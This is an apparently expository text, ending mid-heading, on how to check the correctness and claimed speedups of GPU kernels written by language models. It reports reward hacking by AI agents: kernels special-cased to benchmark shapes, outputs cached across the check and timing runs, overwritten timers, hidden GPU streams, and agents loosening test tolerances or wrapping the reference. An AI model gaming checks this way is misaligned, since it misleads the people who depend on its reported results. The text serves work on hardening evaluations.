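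## Testing whether a generated kernel is correct

A correctness check can miss ordinary programming mistakes as well as exploits. Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, examined 6,988 level 2 kernels from Sakana AI's published dataset, all of which had passed KernelBench's check, and found defects in 600. For 226 of these, they produced an input on which the kernel gave a wrong answer when run. The other 374 broke the rules of CUDA programming, for instance by letting threads read memory that other threads were still writing, which can make the answer right on one run and wrong on the next.

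One defective kernel was supposed to sum a column of numbers and apply the GELU activation function. A loop stopped one step early, so the kernel summed only half the column. With KernelBench's random inputs, both the half sum and the full sum are strongly negative, and GELU returns almost zero for any strongly negative input. Across 400,000 simulated outputs, the defective and correct kernels differed by at most 0.0005, within the check's tolerance of 0.01.

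Engineers have stronger checks available. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, although repeated runs catch some faults that fuzzing misses.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inputs with a tolerance | Most plain arithmetic mistakes | Faults that those inputs hide, and errors within the tolerance | A few runs |
| Varied values and shapes | Mistakes at the edges of arrays, or with negative numbers | Faults that need an unusual combination of values | A few runs, and the work of choosing inputs |
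| Seeded fuzzing against a high-precision reference | Faults that nobody thought to test for, and smaller errors | Faults that random cases rarely trigger | Often dozens or hundreds of runs, and a slow reference |
| Repeated runs on the same input | Thread races and reads of leftover memory | Kernels that are wrong in the same way every time | A few runs, with no reference |
| Written specification | Failures on inputs that the kernel claims to handle | Whatever the resulting tests don't sample | Expert time for each kind of kernel |
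| Machine-checked proof | Every departure from the specification, for all inputs it covers | A wrong specification, and usually rounding error | Far more expert and computer time |

### Why a check needs a tolerance

Two correct GPU kernels can give slightly different outputs because of rounding, so a test that requires identical outputs would reject many correct kernels. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. So 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. Different kernels split a long sum among many threads in different ways, which changes the order in which the numbers are added.

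Most checks accept an output if, for every element,

|output − reference| ≤ absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × |reference|

With both tolerances at 0.0001, an output whose correct value is 1,000 can be off by about 0.1. An output whose correct value is 0.000001 can be off by about 0.0001, which is 100 times the correct value.

Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, found three wrong kernels that pass KernelBench's softmax task for this reason. Each row in the task has 393,216 numbers, so the correct outputs average about 0.0000025. One kernel lacked a barrier, the instruction that makes threads wait for each other. Another never wrote half of its outputs, and the third stored every value one position too far to the right. As in the earlier softmax example, a kernel that returns only zeros also passes, because with these inputs no correct output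 can exceed e / 393,216, or about 0.000007.

Martínez and Sorensen also found correct kernels that fail the test. A textbook matrix-vector multiplication, which adds about a million products from left to right, differed from PyTorch's answer by up to 53.5. Kahan summation, which tracks the digits lost at each addition, cut the difference to about 0.03 with no other change to the algorithm. The outputs should be about 262,000, the expected sum of a million products of random numbers between 0 and 1, although Martínez and Sorensen describe them as of order one. At that size, 53.5 is an error of 0.02%, and 0.03 is the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers.

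Hardware settings can cause the same problem. Five matrix multiplications written in Triton, a language for GPU kernels, failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 but passed at 0.001. By default, Triton rounds the inputs to a shorter format that newer Nvidia chips multiply faster. Turning off this rounding made all five pass at 0.0001 but slowed them down.

No single threshold accepts every correct kernel and rejects every incorrect one. In *Beyond atol and rtol*, Shi (2026) measured the tolerance needed to accept every correct version of one normalization kernel. It was 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125, or 20 times as large, on rows of values close to zero.

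Real software libraries have the same difficulty. A test in vLLM, a library for running language models, set both tolerances to 0.5 and missed a bug that corrupted outputs. PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of correct runs of kernels from Liger-Kernel, a library for training language models. The low-precision PyTorch reference was often less accurate than the kernel being tested.

Shi's alternative uses the inputs to calculate how much rounding error a correct kernel could make in each output. On 13 kernels from three libraries, this method caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed-tolerance rules each caught between 59 and 83. It rejected none of 33,960 correct runs on each of two GPUs. The guarantee depends on assumptions about how rounding errors behave, and an engineer has to write down the number format used at each step. A check typically takes milliseconds, 83 times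 as long as the kernel.

### Varying the values and shapes

KernelBench draws many of its inputs from between 0 and 1. ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, does nothing to such inputs, so a kernel that leaves it out will pass no matter how many of these random inputs the harness tries.

In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) planted small faults in correct kernels for 188 KernelBench problems. They kept the 7,384 faults that they could expose with at least one fair input. KernelBench's five random inputs missed 16.9% of these.

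| Kind of fault | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus instead of minus | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Swapped rows and columns | 14.4% |
| Meaning of the operation | Wrong choice between tied values | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Skipping the last, partly filled block | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | Missing barrier | 27.8% |
| Precision | Adding in 16-bit instead of 32-bit | 78.6% |

The precision figure depends heavily on the tolerance. Du and colleagues used 0.01, while Martínez and Sorensen give KernelBench's tolerance for 32-bit kernels as 0.0001, which should miss fewer of these faults. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 raised overall detection by 4.5 percentage points. The hidden input distributions in KernelBench-Verified, a stricter version of the benchmark, raised it by 4.0 points.

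Tests can be improved without adding runs. Two inputs per problem, usually an ordinary random one and one chosen to expose likely faults, caught 98.0% of the planted faults. A fairer estimate is 94.8%, which the researchers got by choosing the inputs using half the faults and scoring them on the other half.

But harsher inputs can also make a correct kernel fail. If large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, the rounding error becomes large relative to the result. In one sum of 4,096 terms, multiplying such inputs by 300 caused this failure. Any new test input should therefore first go through a kernel known to be correct.

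*KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied wider tests to 838 published kernels. Of the 548 that passed five random inputs, 136 failed when the tests varied the values or the way the program called the kernel, still in 32-bit arithmetic. Another 362 failed only with 16-bit inputs, mostly because they rejected them, and their publishers had generally not promised to support that format. The 498 kernels that failed should therefore not all be counted as defective. Even the first 136 failures depend on the paper's assumption that a kernel should accept any finite number.

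### Sarkar's fuzzing study

Fuzzing generates many test cases automatically. In seeded fuzzing, a stored starting number determines every case, so an engineer can reproduce any failure exactly.

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, compared a fuzzer with the standard check on 24 kernels. Fifteen were correct, and Sarkar put a known bug in each of the other nine, such as a missing square root or a missing factor of 0.5. The fuzzer ran 30 cases per kernel in each of two number formats, using array sizes such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025. It compared each output with a reference computed in 64-bit arithmetic, which carries about 16 significant digits.

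| | Standard check: one shape, fixed tolerance | Seeded fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| 9 buggy kernels | All accepted | All rejected |
| 15 correct kernels | All accepted | All accepted |

A softmax bug shows why input sizes matter. Suppose a kernel processes numbers in blocks of four and has only three to process, so it must fill the empty slot. It should use minus infinity, whose exponential is 0, but the buggy kernel uses 0, whose exponential is 1. If the three inputs are all 0, each output should be 1/3, but the kernel returns 1/4. With 256 inputs, every block is full and the bug has no effect. Sarkar's fuzzer caught the actual bug in 13 of 30 cases.

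These results show that certain bugs can pass the standard check, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Catching all nine buggy kernels is also limited evidence, because a method that caught only 72% of bugs would still have a 5% chance of doing so. That calculation assumes the nine are a random sample of real bugs, but Sarkar wrote them himself from known error patterns. Some of the kernels were CPU code standing in for GPU code, and only four of the nine buggy ones ran in Triton on a GPU. He later added another pair of kernels and got the same verdicts on five types of GPU, which shows that the results don't depend on the hardware but doesn't make the sample more representative.

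Larger tests have given worse results. Du and colleagues rebuilt a fuzzer from Sarkar's description and found that it caught 86.2% of their planted faults but rejected correct kernels 107 times. Their version may differ from his. Sarkar's companion paper, *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026), sets each tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of measured errors. When Shi set tolerances this way from earlier correct runs, 31 to 41% of later correct runs failed, depending on the library.

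*Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) also supports limiting the kinds of test inputs used. It reports that testing with unusual sizes alone had a detection rate of 78% on ten buggy kernels and raised no false alarms on 16 correct ones. Adding infinities and "not a number" (NaN) values raised the detection rate to 99% but flagged 94% of the correct kernels, because the check treated any NaN in the output as a failure, even when the input contained one.

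### Diagnosing a 104-fold speedup

Wafer, a company that uses language models to write GPU kernels, describes a false result from its own system in *Case Study* (2026). The kernel, written for AMD's MI300X chip, combined a matrix multiplication, dropout (which randomly zeroes some values during training) and a softmax. The test harness recorded a 104.89x speedup over PyTorch and accepted the output.

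The kernel's run time of 0.020 milliseconds was impossibly short. The matrix multiplication alone needs 128 × 16,384 × 16,384, or about 34 billion, multiply-and-add steps. Finishing them in that time would require about 1.7 quadrillion steps per second, far more than the chip can do.

**The tolerance was too loose.** The softmax's 16,384 outputs average about 0.00006, and the absolute tolerance was 0.001, about 16 times larger.

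The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of fast shared memory, but each group of threads on this chip can use at most 65,536. Its main array took up the whole limit, and two small arrays of 128 bytes each added the excess. According to Wafer, the kernel read and wrote uninitialized memory through these small arrays.

Version 6 of AMD's GPU software launched the kernel without reporting the error, but version 7 checks the memory request first and blocks the launch.

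The overflow explains the wrong output better than it explains the speed. The published code does the multiplication before it uses the small arrays, so a kernel that executed every line would still have taken much longer. Most likely, the kernel stopped early or never ran properly, which fits the "silent kernel failure" described in Wafer's new error message.

Wafer noticed the problem because the speedup looked wrong, but rerunning its existing checks didn't catch it. The harness already ran each kernel several times to compare timings, but discarded the outputs. Wafer changed the harness to compare the outputs bit by bit. Leftover memory tends to differ between runs, so the broken kernel now fails.

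This check needs no reference and no tolerance, but it can't catch the softmax kernel that always returns zeros. It can also reject legitimate kernels whose threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Making such a kernel deterministic can slow it down. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) cites a measurement in which determinism reduced the throughput of one training step by up to 37.9% in FlashAttention-3, a widely used kernel for language models. Engineers can instead allow a small difference between runs, based on the expected rounding error.

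Nvidia's Compute Sanitizer checks for races and memory errors more directly by monitoring a kernel as it runs. It flagged Martínez and Sorensen's softmax kernel with the missing barrier, but also reported races, possibly false alarms, in Nvidia's own matrix multiplication kernels. It reported a problem in 295 of the 600 defective kernels in Biberstein and colleagues' set.

### Declaring where a kernel must work

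Whether a failed test matters depends on which inputs the kernel is supposed to handle, and for most kernels nobody has written this down. A kernel that works only with 512 columns, like the earlier example, has a bug if its users expect it to handle any size, but not if its documentation allows only 512.

Veit proposes a written contract for each kernel, with eight parts: an identifier, the type of operation, the permitted inputs, the required output, the tolerance, the reference, the test procedure, and the pattern of results that would indicate a violation. The permitted inputs are defined by their number format, shape and range of values, such as dimensions that are multiples of 16 and values smaller than 1,000.

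In an example for FlashAttention-3, the contract allows one dimension to be 64, 128 or 256 and requires an error message for anything else. The test covers those sizes and their neighbours, such as 63 and 65. A kernel that returns a wrong answer for 96 instead of an error message violates the contract, even if it is correct at the three permitted sizes.

A separate contract covers accuracy, and Veit argues that its tolerance should come from the number format and the operation. Copying the measured error of an existing kernel would be circular, because any less accurate kernel would then fail by definition. Setting the tolerance is hard even in his own example, which allows 0.5% error for inputs in an 8-bit format whose rounding error can reach 6.25%, but doesn't say which format the output uses. A kernel that stored its output in the same 8-bit format could not reliably meet the limit.

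Each contract also needs a deliberately bad kernel that passes basic tests but violates the contract. If the test procedure can't distinguish this kernel from a good one, the contract needs a better test before a search starts to rely on it.

A contract only helps with faults it covers. Veit attributes the Sakana AI incident to a failure to test shapes beyond those in the benchmark. A shape contract would have exposed kernels with hard-coded sizes, but not the kernel that returned a constant because the task's answer was constant. The memory-reuse flaw was in the harness, so a contract would have caught it only if the test procedure also specified how to run the two programs.

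### Proving a kernel correct

A proof covers every permitted input, including those that testing would leave out. Martínez and Sorensen point out that a kernel could contain hidden code that activates only when a particular value appears in the input. Random testing would almost certainly miss such code.

Biberstein and colleagues' system, DIRIGO, offers a partial solution by proving results for one output element at a time. It traces the element back through both programs to the inputs that affect it, then uses an automatic solver to check whether any values of those inputs would make the two programs' results differ. Bugs usually affect many outputs, so checking a few is often enough to find them. DIRIGO found 97.3% of the 600 defects within two minutes each. It also proved 1,646 kernels correct at every output. However, 1,872 kernels used features it doesn't support and 1,175 timed out,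 so the dataset probably contains more than 600 defective kernels.

Martínez and Sorensen produced verified kernels for all 100 level 1 tasks in KernelBench. They used Kuiper, a framework in which a program includes a specification of what it must compute. For matrix multiplication, the specification requires each output cell to equal the dot product of the matching row and column. Each thread has permission to read the inputs but to write only its own output cell. A verifier checks that the code meets the specification for every input, and Kuiper then translates the program into CUDA.

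Language-model agents wrote almost all of the code. For each task, an agent first wrote a kernel and ran KernelBench's tests, because a failed test wastes much less effort than a failed proof. It then wrote the specification and the proof, using the verifier's error messages to fix mistakes. People designed much of the shared library, helped when agents got stuck, and reviewed every result. With the library, a typical task took about 60 to 150 lines.

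These proofs leave several things uncovered:

- **Rounding error.** Most of the specifications say only that the output approximates the exact mathematical result, without limiting the error. Both the matrix-vector kernel that was off by 53.5 and the version that was off by 0.03 meet the same specification. Only simple operations such as ReLU have exact specifications. The text counts 14 of these, but the table in the appendix marks 22.
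- **The specification itself.** A proof of the wrong statement is worthless. Reviewers have to read each specification, although it is much shorter than the kernel.
- **The tools and the hardware.** The guarantee depends on the verifier, the translation to CUDA, Nvidia's compiler and the chip. Small pieces of ordinary code that connect each kernel to PyTorch are also unverified, and a few technical steps in the proofs remain assumptions.
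- **Speed.** The kernels are not yet competitive with hand-tuned CUDA.

Early on, agents repeatedly submitted wrappers that called the PyTorch reference instead of implementing the kernel, or test scripts with looser tolerances. The verifier's language has a command, *admit*, that accepts a claim without proof, so the researchers scanned every kernel for it and similar commands.

Other projects verify CUDA code after a model has written it. *ProofWright* (2025) proved that 74% of one model's level 1 kernels were free of memory errors and races, but Martínez and Sorensen put the share it proved equivalent to the reference at only 14%. Proving memory safety is useful, but a memory-safe kernel can still return only zeros. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) translates a limited range of CUDA programs into Lean, a proof language. It also uses VerCors, another verification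 tool, which checks only the properties that someone has written as annotations.

### Which check for which kernel

For a research prototype, two or three well-chosen inputs, one awkward array size and a repeated run are usually enough. The absolute tolerance should be well below the typical size of the output. These checks take a few extra runs, and a wrong kernel wastes an afternoon of the researcher's time.

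Anyone publishing a speedup should add fuzzing against a 64-bit reference, a sanitizer run and, where the kernel allows it, a short symbolic check like DIRIGO's. A team doing a large search can run these slower checks on only the final candidates.

A kernel in a shared library needs a written contract because its users will try sizes and values that its author never considered. The tests should cover the edges of the declared range in every supported number format, and engineers should rerun them when the compiler or GPU software changes. Error limits calculated for each input, like Shi's, are worth the effort because the same tests will run for years.

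Kernels need the most checking when they are used to train a production model. A slightly wrong kernel may not crash, and its errors can end up in the model's weights after weeks of expensive computing. Proving the algorithm and its memory use correct is valuable for the kernels that do most of the computation, but training often uses 16-bit numbers, so engineers still need numerical tests for the rounding errors that the proof doesn't cover.

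They can also check results while training runs. Freivalds' algorithm tests whether C is the product of A and B by comparing C × x with A × (B × x) for a random vector x, which takes far less arithmetic than repeating the full multiplication. On an Nvidia H100 with 32-bit matrices of 32,768 rows and columns, Veit measured an overhead of 0.48% for ten random vectors. The overhead was 2.69% with 16-bit numbers and 185% for 32-bit matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, so the method suits only large multiplications. It detects faults in the chip as well as in the kernel, but misses errors below its tolerance.

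## Judging a claimed speedup: baselines, timing and averages

The claimed speedup for a correct kernel can still be wrong, because an error in either the baseline's time or the kernel's time distorts the ratio. An auditor can check the baseline first, then the timer, then whether the difference exceeds the noise, and finally how much the kernel speeds up the whole program.

### Is the baseline what people run?

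Recent Nvidia GPUs have Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices much faster than the chip's ordinary cores. PyTorch can use them for 32-bit matrix multiplications if it first rounds the numbers to TF32, a 19-bit format. Triton did similar rounding by default in Martínez and Sorensen's tests. PyTorch leaves TF32 off unless the user turns it on with one line of code, and KernelBench times its reference with TF32 off. A generated kernel can therefore call the same Nvidia matrix library as the reference, enable TF32, and record a speedup of up to eight times.

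In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) timed the reference again with TF32 on. They also tightened the correctness check by running each kernel on four sets of inputs: the usual random numbers between 0 and 1, and the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. They ran all timings on the usual inputs, using an Nvidia H200.

Seven language models each wrote five kernels for every task, and the researchers kept the fastest correct one. They used all 250 KernelBench tasks except three whose answer is always zero. GPT-5.5 had returned zeros on those three and recorded speedups of 34, 71 and 235.

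| Model | Average speedup over PyTorch with TF32 | Tasks solved correctly | Tasks where the kernel beat PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 98.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 90.7% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 89.9% | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 87.9% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 94.3% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 96.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47 | 93.5% | 40.9% |

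An average of 0.88 means GPT-5.5's kernels typically took about 14% longer than PyTorch. Under the original rules, the same model had scored 1.43.

The new baseline and the new inputs affected different tasks. On level 2, where most tasks contain a matrix multiplication or convolution, the new baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra inputs lowered it only to 0.85. On level 1, which has many simple operations that TF32 doesn't speed up, the extra inputs cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline then cut it to 0.90.

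Zhang and colleagues also found that, of the 250 tasks, 53 were affected by the baseline alone, 29 by the inputs alone, six by both and 162 by neither. They counted a task as affected by the baseline if at least one of the seven models lost half or more of its speedup, and as affected by the inputs if at least one model's kernel passed the usual inputs but failed others. The 35 tasks affected by the inputs are a total across all seven models, so any single model would have a lower count.

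Zhang and colleagues say that practitioners use TF32 but offer no survey, and a user who keeps PyTorch's default settings gets the slower baseline. One of their examples also suggests that a missing setting partly explains the 0.88. The task multiplies matrices and then applies four small operations. They estimate that PyTorch takes about 0.95 milliseconds with TF32 on, including 0.8 for the multiplication. GPT-5.5's kernel merged the four small operations into one but ran at 0.21 times PyTorch's speed, which implies about 4.5 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues explain that the multiplication takes far longer than any time saved by merging, but that can't make a kernel almost five times slower. More likely, the kernel's own multiplication ran in full 32-bit precision. Someone who installed the kernel as written would still get the slowdown, but changing one setting might remove most of it.

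Their experiment with BF16, a 16-bit format, supports this reading. PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores for BF16 by default, so the setting gives neither side an advantage. With BF16, GPT-5.5's average speedup was 1.63 on level 2 and 1.12 on level 3, but still 0.90 on level 1. But it produced fewer correct kernels, solving 84.5% of level 2 tasks instead of 99%.

PyTorch can also compile a model before running it, which merges small operations automatically. Zhang and colleagues didn't use this option because it fails on some models, and they expect it would have widened the gap on levels 2 and 3. A user whose model compiles should use the compiled version as the baseline.

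### Kernels that fit the test inputs

The largest speedup in the study, 374 times, came from a ReLU kernel. GPT-5.5's code returns the input unchanged if its shape exactly matches the benchmark's, 4,096 by 393,216. The result is correct on the benchmark because ReLU changes only negative numbers and the test input has none. For any other shape, the code runs a proper ReLU kernel.

Testing with other array sizes, a standard part of fuzzing, would not catch this exploit because the code behaves correctly at every other size. Negating the inputs while keeping their shape exposes it.

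After both corrections, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read the source code of each one. Both judges flagged the same six. On review, the researchers accepted two of them, which merely had the task's array size written into a loop, and counted the other four as reward hacking:

- One multiplies each row of predictions by the wrong label. The data are random, so the average loss comes out almost the same.
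- A second replaces a normalization factor with a constant that is right unless part of the data is close to zero.
- A third starts a recurrent network from zeros instead of random numbers, which saves about 2% of the time.
- The last one multiplies a row of 32,768 numbers together one at a time and stops once the running product reaches zero.

The last case is debatable. Multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 shrinks the running product to zero within about 150 steps, and it then stays zero unless the row contains an infinity or a "not a number" value. The kernel's answers are therefore right for any ordinary input, but its 4.3-fold speedup isn't general, because on a row of numbers close to 1 the product might never reach zero and the kernel would have to compute every step.

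Four false speedups out of 453 is probably an undercount. Each judge also flagged kernels that the other accepted, 42 in all. The 34 that only GPT-5.5 flagged mostly concern unusual values, but the eight that only Claude flagged contain algebra that Zhang and colleagues call incorrect, with errors small enough to pass. Both judges were among the seven models that wrote the kernels. Their acceptance of the other 405 is useful evidence, but weaker than a test that runs the code.

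The researchers removed the test inputs and array sizes from the instructions for the four tasks with confirmed hacks and had the models try again. None of the new kernels had the same fault.

### Is the timer measuring the work?

GPU kernels run asynchronously, so when a program launches one, the CPU queues it and moves on without waiting for it to finish. A script that reads the clock just before and after the launch measures only the time needed to queue the kernel. If launching takes 0.01 milliseconds and running takes 20, the script will record 0.01. If the script waits for the baseline to finish but not for the new kernel, two identical kernels will appear to differ in speed by a factor of 2,000.

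To time a kernel correctly, a script can synchronize, which means waiting for the GPU to finish all its work before each clock reading. Alternatively, it can queue CUDA events before and after the kernel, and the GPU records when it reaches each one. Events leave out some of the launch overhead on the CPU, so the two programs being compared need the same kind of timer.

Launching kernels can take up most of the run time when the input is small. In an invented example, PyTorch runs four operations one after the other, and a generated kernel merges them into one. Each launch takes 8 microseconds.

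| | PyTorch, four launches (µs) | Merged kernel, one launch (µs) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small input | 4 × (8 + 1) = 36 | 8 + 3 = 11 | 3.3 |
| Input 1,000 times larger | 4 × (8 + 1,000) = 4,032 | 8 + 3,000 = 3,008 | 1.3 |

Both speedups are real. The first mostly reflects having fewer launches, though, and it would mislead anyone whose inputs are large.

The first few runs of a program are also slower than the rest, because the software may still be compiling code or requesting memory, and the GPU may not have reached full speed. Suppose a script times the same kernel under two names, with ten runs for each. Under the first name, one run takes 50 milliseconds and the other nine take 2 milliseconds each, for an average of 6.8 milliseconds. Under the second name, the GPU is already warm and the runs average 2 milliseconds, so the kernel appears to be 3.4 times faster even though the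 code is identical. Running each program a few times before starting the timer prevents this.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Nvidia, runs each kernel ten times as a warm-up and then times 50 runs, and it repeats this three times. Before every timed run, it overwrites the GPU's cache, since data left over from the previous run would make the next one unrealistically fast. It also fixes the GPU's clock speed, which otherwise changes with temperature and power use. Most tasks come with about 16 input sizes, so a kernel tuned to a single size gains less.

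### Comparing the time with the hardware limit

The chip's specifications limit every kernel's speed, as in the earlier matrix multiplication example. Lin and colleagues call the resulting lower bound on runtime the speed of light (SOL):

minimum time = the larger of (arithmetic operations / peak arithmetic rate) and (bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Suppose a kernel must read 4 gigabytes from the memory of an Nvidia H100, which can deliver at most 3.35 terabytes per second. This takes at least 4 / 3,350 seconds, or about 1.2 milliseconds. If the measured time is 0.3 milliseconds, either the kernel skipped some of its input or the timer did not cover all of the work.

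Anyone could have caught the ReLU kernel with the same arithmetic, without reading its code. The input holds about 1.6 billion numbers of four bytes each, or 6.4 gigabytes. Reading it and writing a result of the same size moves 12.9 gigabytes, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds at the H200's 4.8 terabytes per second. A genuine kernel could be 374 times faster than PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least a second.

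SOL-ExecBench has 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models, and a program calculates the bound for each one. The benchmark then scores each kernel by how much of the distance to the bound it covers:

score = (baseline time − bound) / ((kernel time − bound) + (baseline time − bound))

With a baseline of 100 microseconds and a bound of 50, the scores are:

| Kernel time (µs) | Speedup | Score |
|---|---|---|
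| 200 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 75 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

A speedup of 1.67 is excellent here because the maximum possible is 2. If the hardware bound were 5 microseconds, the same kernel would score only 0.63, since it would be 12 times slower than the bound. In Lin and colleagues' data, speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation (0.10) with distance from the bound.

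They also report, as validation, that the score has a correlation of 0.98 with the share of possible improvement achieved. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the score can be calculated directly from that share. If h is the share, and PyTorch's time is the baseline for both, the score's formula simplifies to 1 / (2 − h), and the correlation shows only that this curve is nearly straight. By the same formula, the median score of 0.732 for Nvidia's own optimization agents means they typically closed about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the hardware limit.

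The bound can be too high or too low. Lin and colleagues calculate it from the shapes of the arrays, not their values, so a kernel that exploits a known pattern in the data could legitimately run faster than the bound. This would happen with the diagonal matrix in the AI CUDA Engineer's tasks if the bound were calculated from the reference's full multiplication. For other tasks, the bound may be lower than any real kernel can reach, so a modest false speedup could go undetected. Lin and colleagues treat a time below the bound as a reason to investigate, which seems right.

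Outsiders can't recompute the official scores, because Nvidia has not released the baseline programs that set the 0.5 mark. Nvidia also plans to replace them as better ones appear, so a score of 0.6 next year may require a faster kernel than the same score does today.

### Submissions that cheated the timer

Nvidia's agents submitted about 4,000 kernels while they worked on these tasks. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 of them, or 14.5%, for reward hacking.

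| Exploit | Rejected | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | Calculates in 16 bits, then converts the result to 32 |
| Altered timing code | 134 | Overwrites the function that reports the elapsed time |
| Hidden stream | 100 | Puts the work in a second GPU queue that the timer doesn't cover |
| Stored output | 67 | Saves the answer during the correctness check and returns the copy during timing |
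| Others | 29 | Includes work in background threads, and skipping the calculation after one successful check |

One kernel used a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU work that a program can replay. Recording the graph ran the kernel once and filled the output memory with the right answer, but the recording was empty. Each replay then finished almost instantly and left the earlier answer in place. The cause was a compatibility problem between two software libraries, so the false speedup may well have begun as an accident. The AI CUDA Engineer's retracted speedups also came from a right answer left in memory.

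The benchmark now has a defence for each exploit. Its software checks that nobody has replaced the timing functions, waits for work in every queue, and gives each run fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses, so that a kernel can't recognise inputs it has already processed. A language model also reads the source code before the kernel runs. Lin and colleagues don't report how often these checks miss an exploit or reject a legitimate kernel, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 14.5%.

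Reduced precision is the largest category and the hardest to define. A kernel that calculates in 16 bits still does most of the computation, so its time looks plausible and doesn't violate the hardware bound. PyTorch rounds its inputs when TF32 is on, and that isn't considered cheating. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision in some cases if the result stays within a tight tolerance. For an auditor, the simplest rule is that the baseline and the new kernel should use the same number format, or the report should state the format and error of each.

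### Is the difference real?

Timings can mislead even when the timer works correctly. *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues, 2009) compared two optimization levels of the GCC compiler, -O2 and -O3, on 12 programs while changing only details that should not matter. These included the link order, which is the order in which the build combines the program's compiled files, and the total size of the environment variables, which are text settings that the operating system passes to every program.

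Link order and the size of the environment variables both change where a program's code or data sits in memory, which can affect the processor's caches and branch predictors. For the program perlbench, the speedup of -O3 over -O2 ranged from 0.92 to 1.10 across 33 link orders. For lbm, it ranged from 0.88 to 1.09 as the environment variables grew. A researcher testing lbm could report a 12% slowdown or a 9% speedup depending on, for example, the length of the user name stored in an environment variable.

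Repeating the runs doesn't help, because the effect is the same every time, like the discretization error in a simulator. Mytkowicz and colleagues ran each setup five times and got narrow error bars around contradictory answers. The effects were smaller for most programs, with a median range of 2% for link order on one processor and 8% on another. But the median speedup claimed in the 88 research papers they reviewed was only 10%, and none of those papers dealt with the problem adequately.

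One remedy is to vary details of the setup on purpose and average the results. Across all 484 combinations of 22 link orders and 22 environment sizes, the average speedup of -O3 on perlbench was 1.007 ± 0.003.

Curtsinger and Berger (2013) automated this idea in *STABILIZER*, which moves a running program's functions and data to random addresses every half second, so that each run averages over many layouts. Randomizing slowed programs by a median of 6.7%, but it affects both versions of a program alike.

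"Stabilizer: Statistically Sound Performance Evaluation" tested LLVM's -O3 against -O2 on 18 programs. The difference was statistically significant for nine of them, three of which ran slower with -O3. Across all 18, the paper found no significant effect (p = 0.26) and concluded that the improvement was "indistinguishable from random noise". This is a fair summary of the average, but -O3 probably does change the speed of some individual programs, since chance alone would produce only about one significant result in 18. The same analysis gave p = 0.09 for -O2 against -O1, which also misses the usual 5% threshold, so with only 18 programs the method may not detect a modest real gain.

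Both studies concern CPUs, and neither shows how strongly GPU kernels depend on memory layout. Suppose a learned compiler's search times 1,000 versions of a program that are all equally fast, and chance differences in layout typically shift each version's running time by about 2%. The best version will look about 6.5% faster than average, and repeated timings will show the same gain because the layout is fixed in the compiled file. The gain may vanish when someone adds one line of code and recompiles the program.

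### Error bars and the best of several attempts

A reported speedup needs its own error bar. Kalibera and Jones (2020), in *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals*, examined 122 papers on programming languages and computer systems. They found that 65 reported a performance change as a ratio of two times, and almost none of those mentioned the uncertainty in the ratio.

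One can roughly estimate a speedup's relative standard error by dividing each average's standard error by that average, then taking the square root of the sum of the squares. Suppose a baseline averages 10.0 milliseconds and a new kernel 9.5 over ten runs each, both with a standard deviation of 0.6 milliseconds. The standard errors are 1.9% and 2.0% of the averages, which combine to 2.8%. The speedup is 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.99 to 1.11, so the new kernel might not be faster. With 40 runs each, the interval narrows to between about 1.02 and 1.08.

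This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Forty runs inside one process share memory addresses and probably GPU temperature, so some of them should use a freshly started program, ideally one that has also been recompiled. Alternating between the baseline and the new kernel also stops slow temperature drift from favouring one of them.

Keeping the best of several attempts tends to overstate the speedup, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If five kernels are equally fast and each average time has an error of 3%, the one with the best time will typically appear about 3.5% faster than it is. Zhang and colleagues report the best of five, so their figures probably overstate the models' speed slightly. This makes their finding that no model beat PyTorch on average somewhat more convincing. An auditor should ask how many attempts a team made, since the best of 40 isn't comparable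 with a single attempt, and whether the team timed the winner again afterwards.

### Which average?

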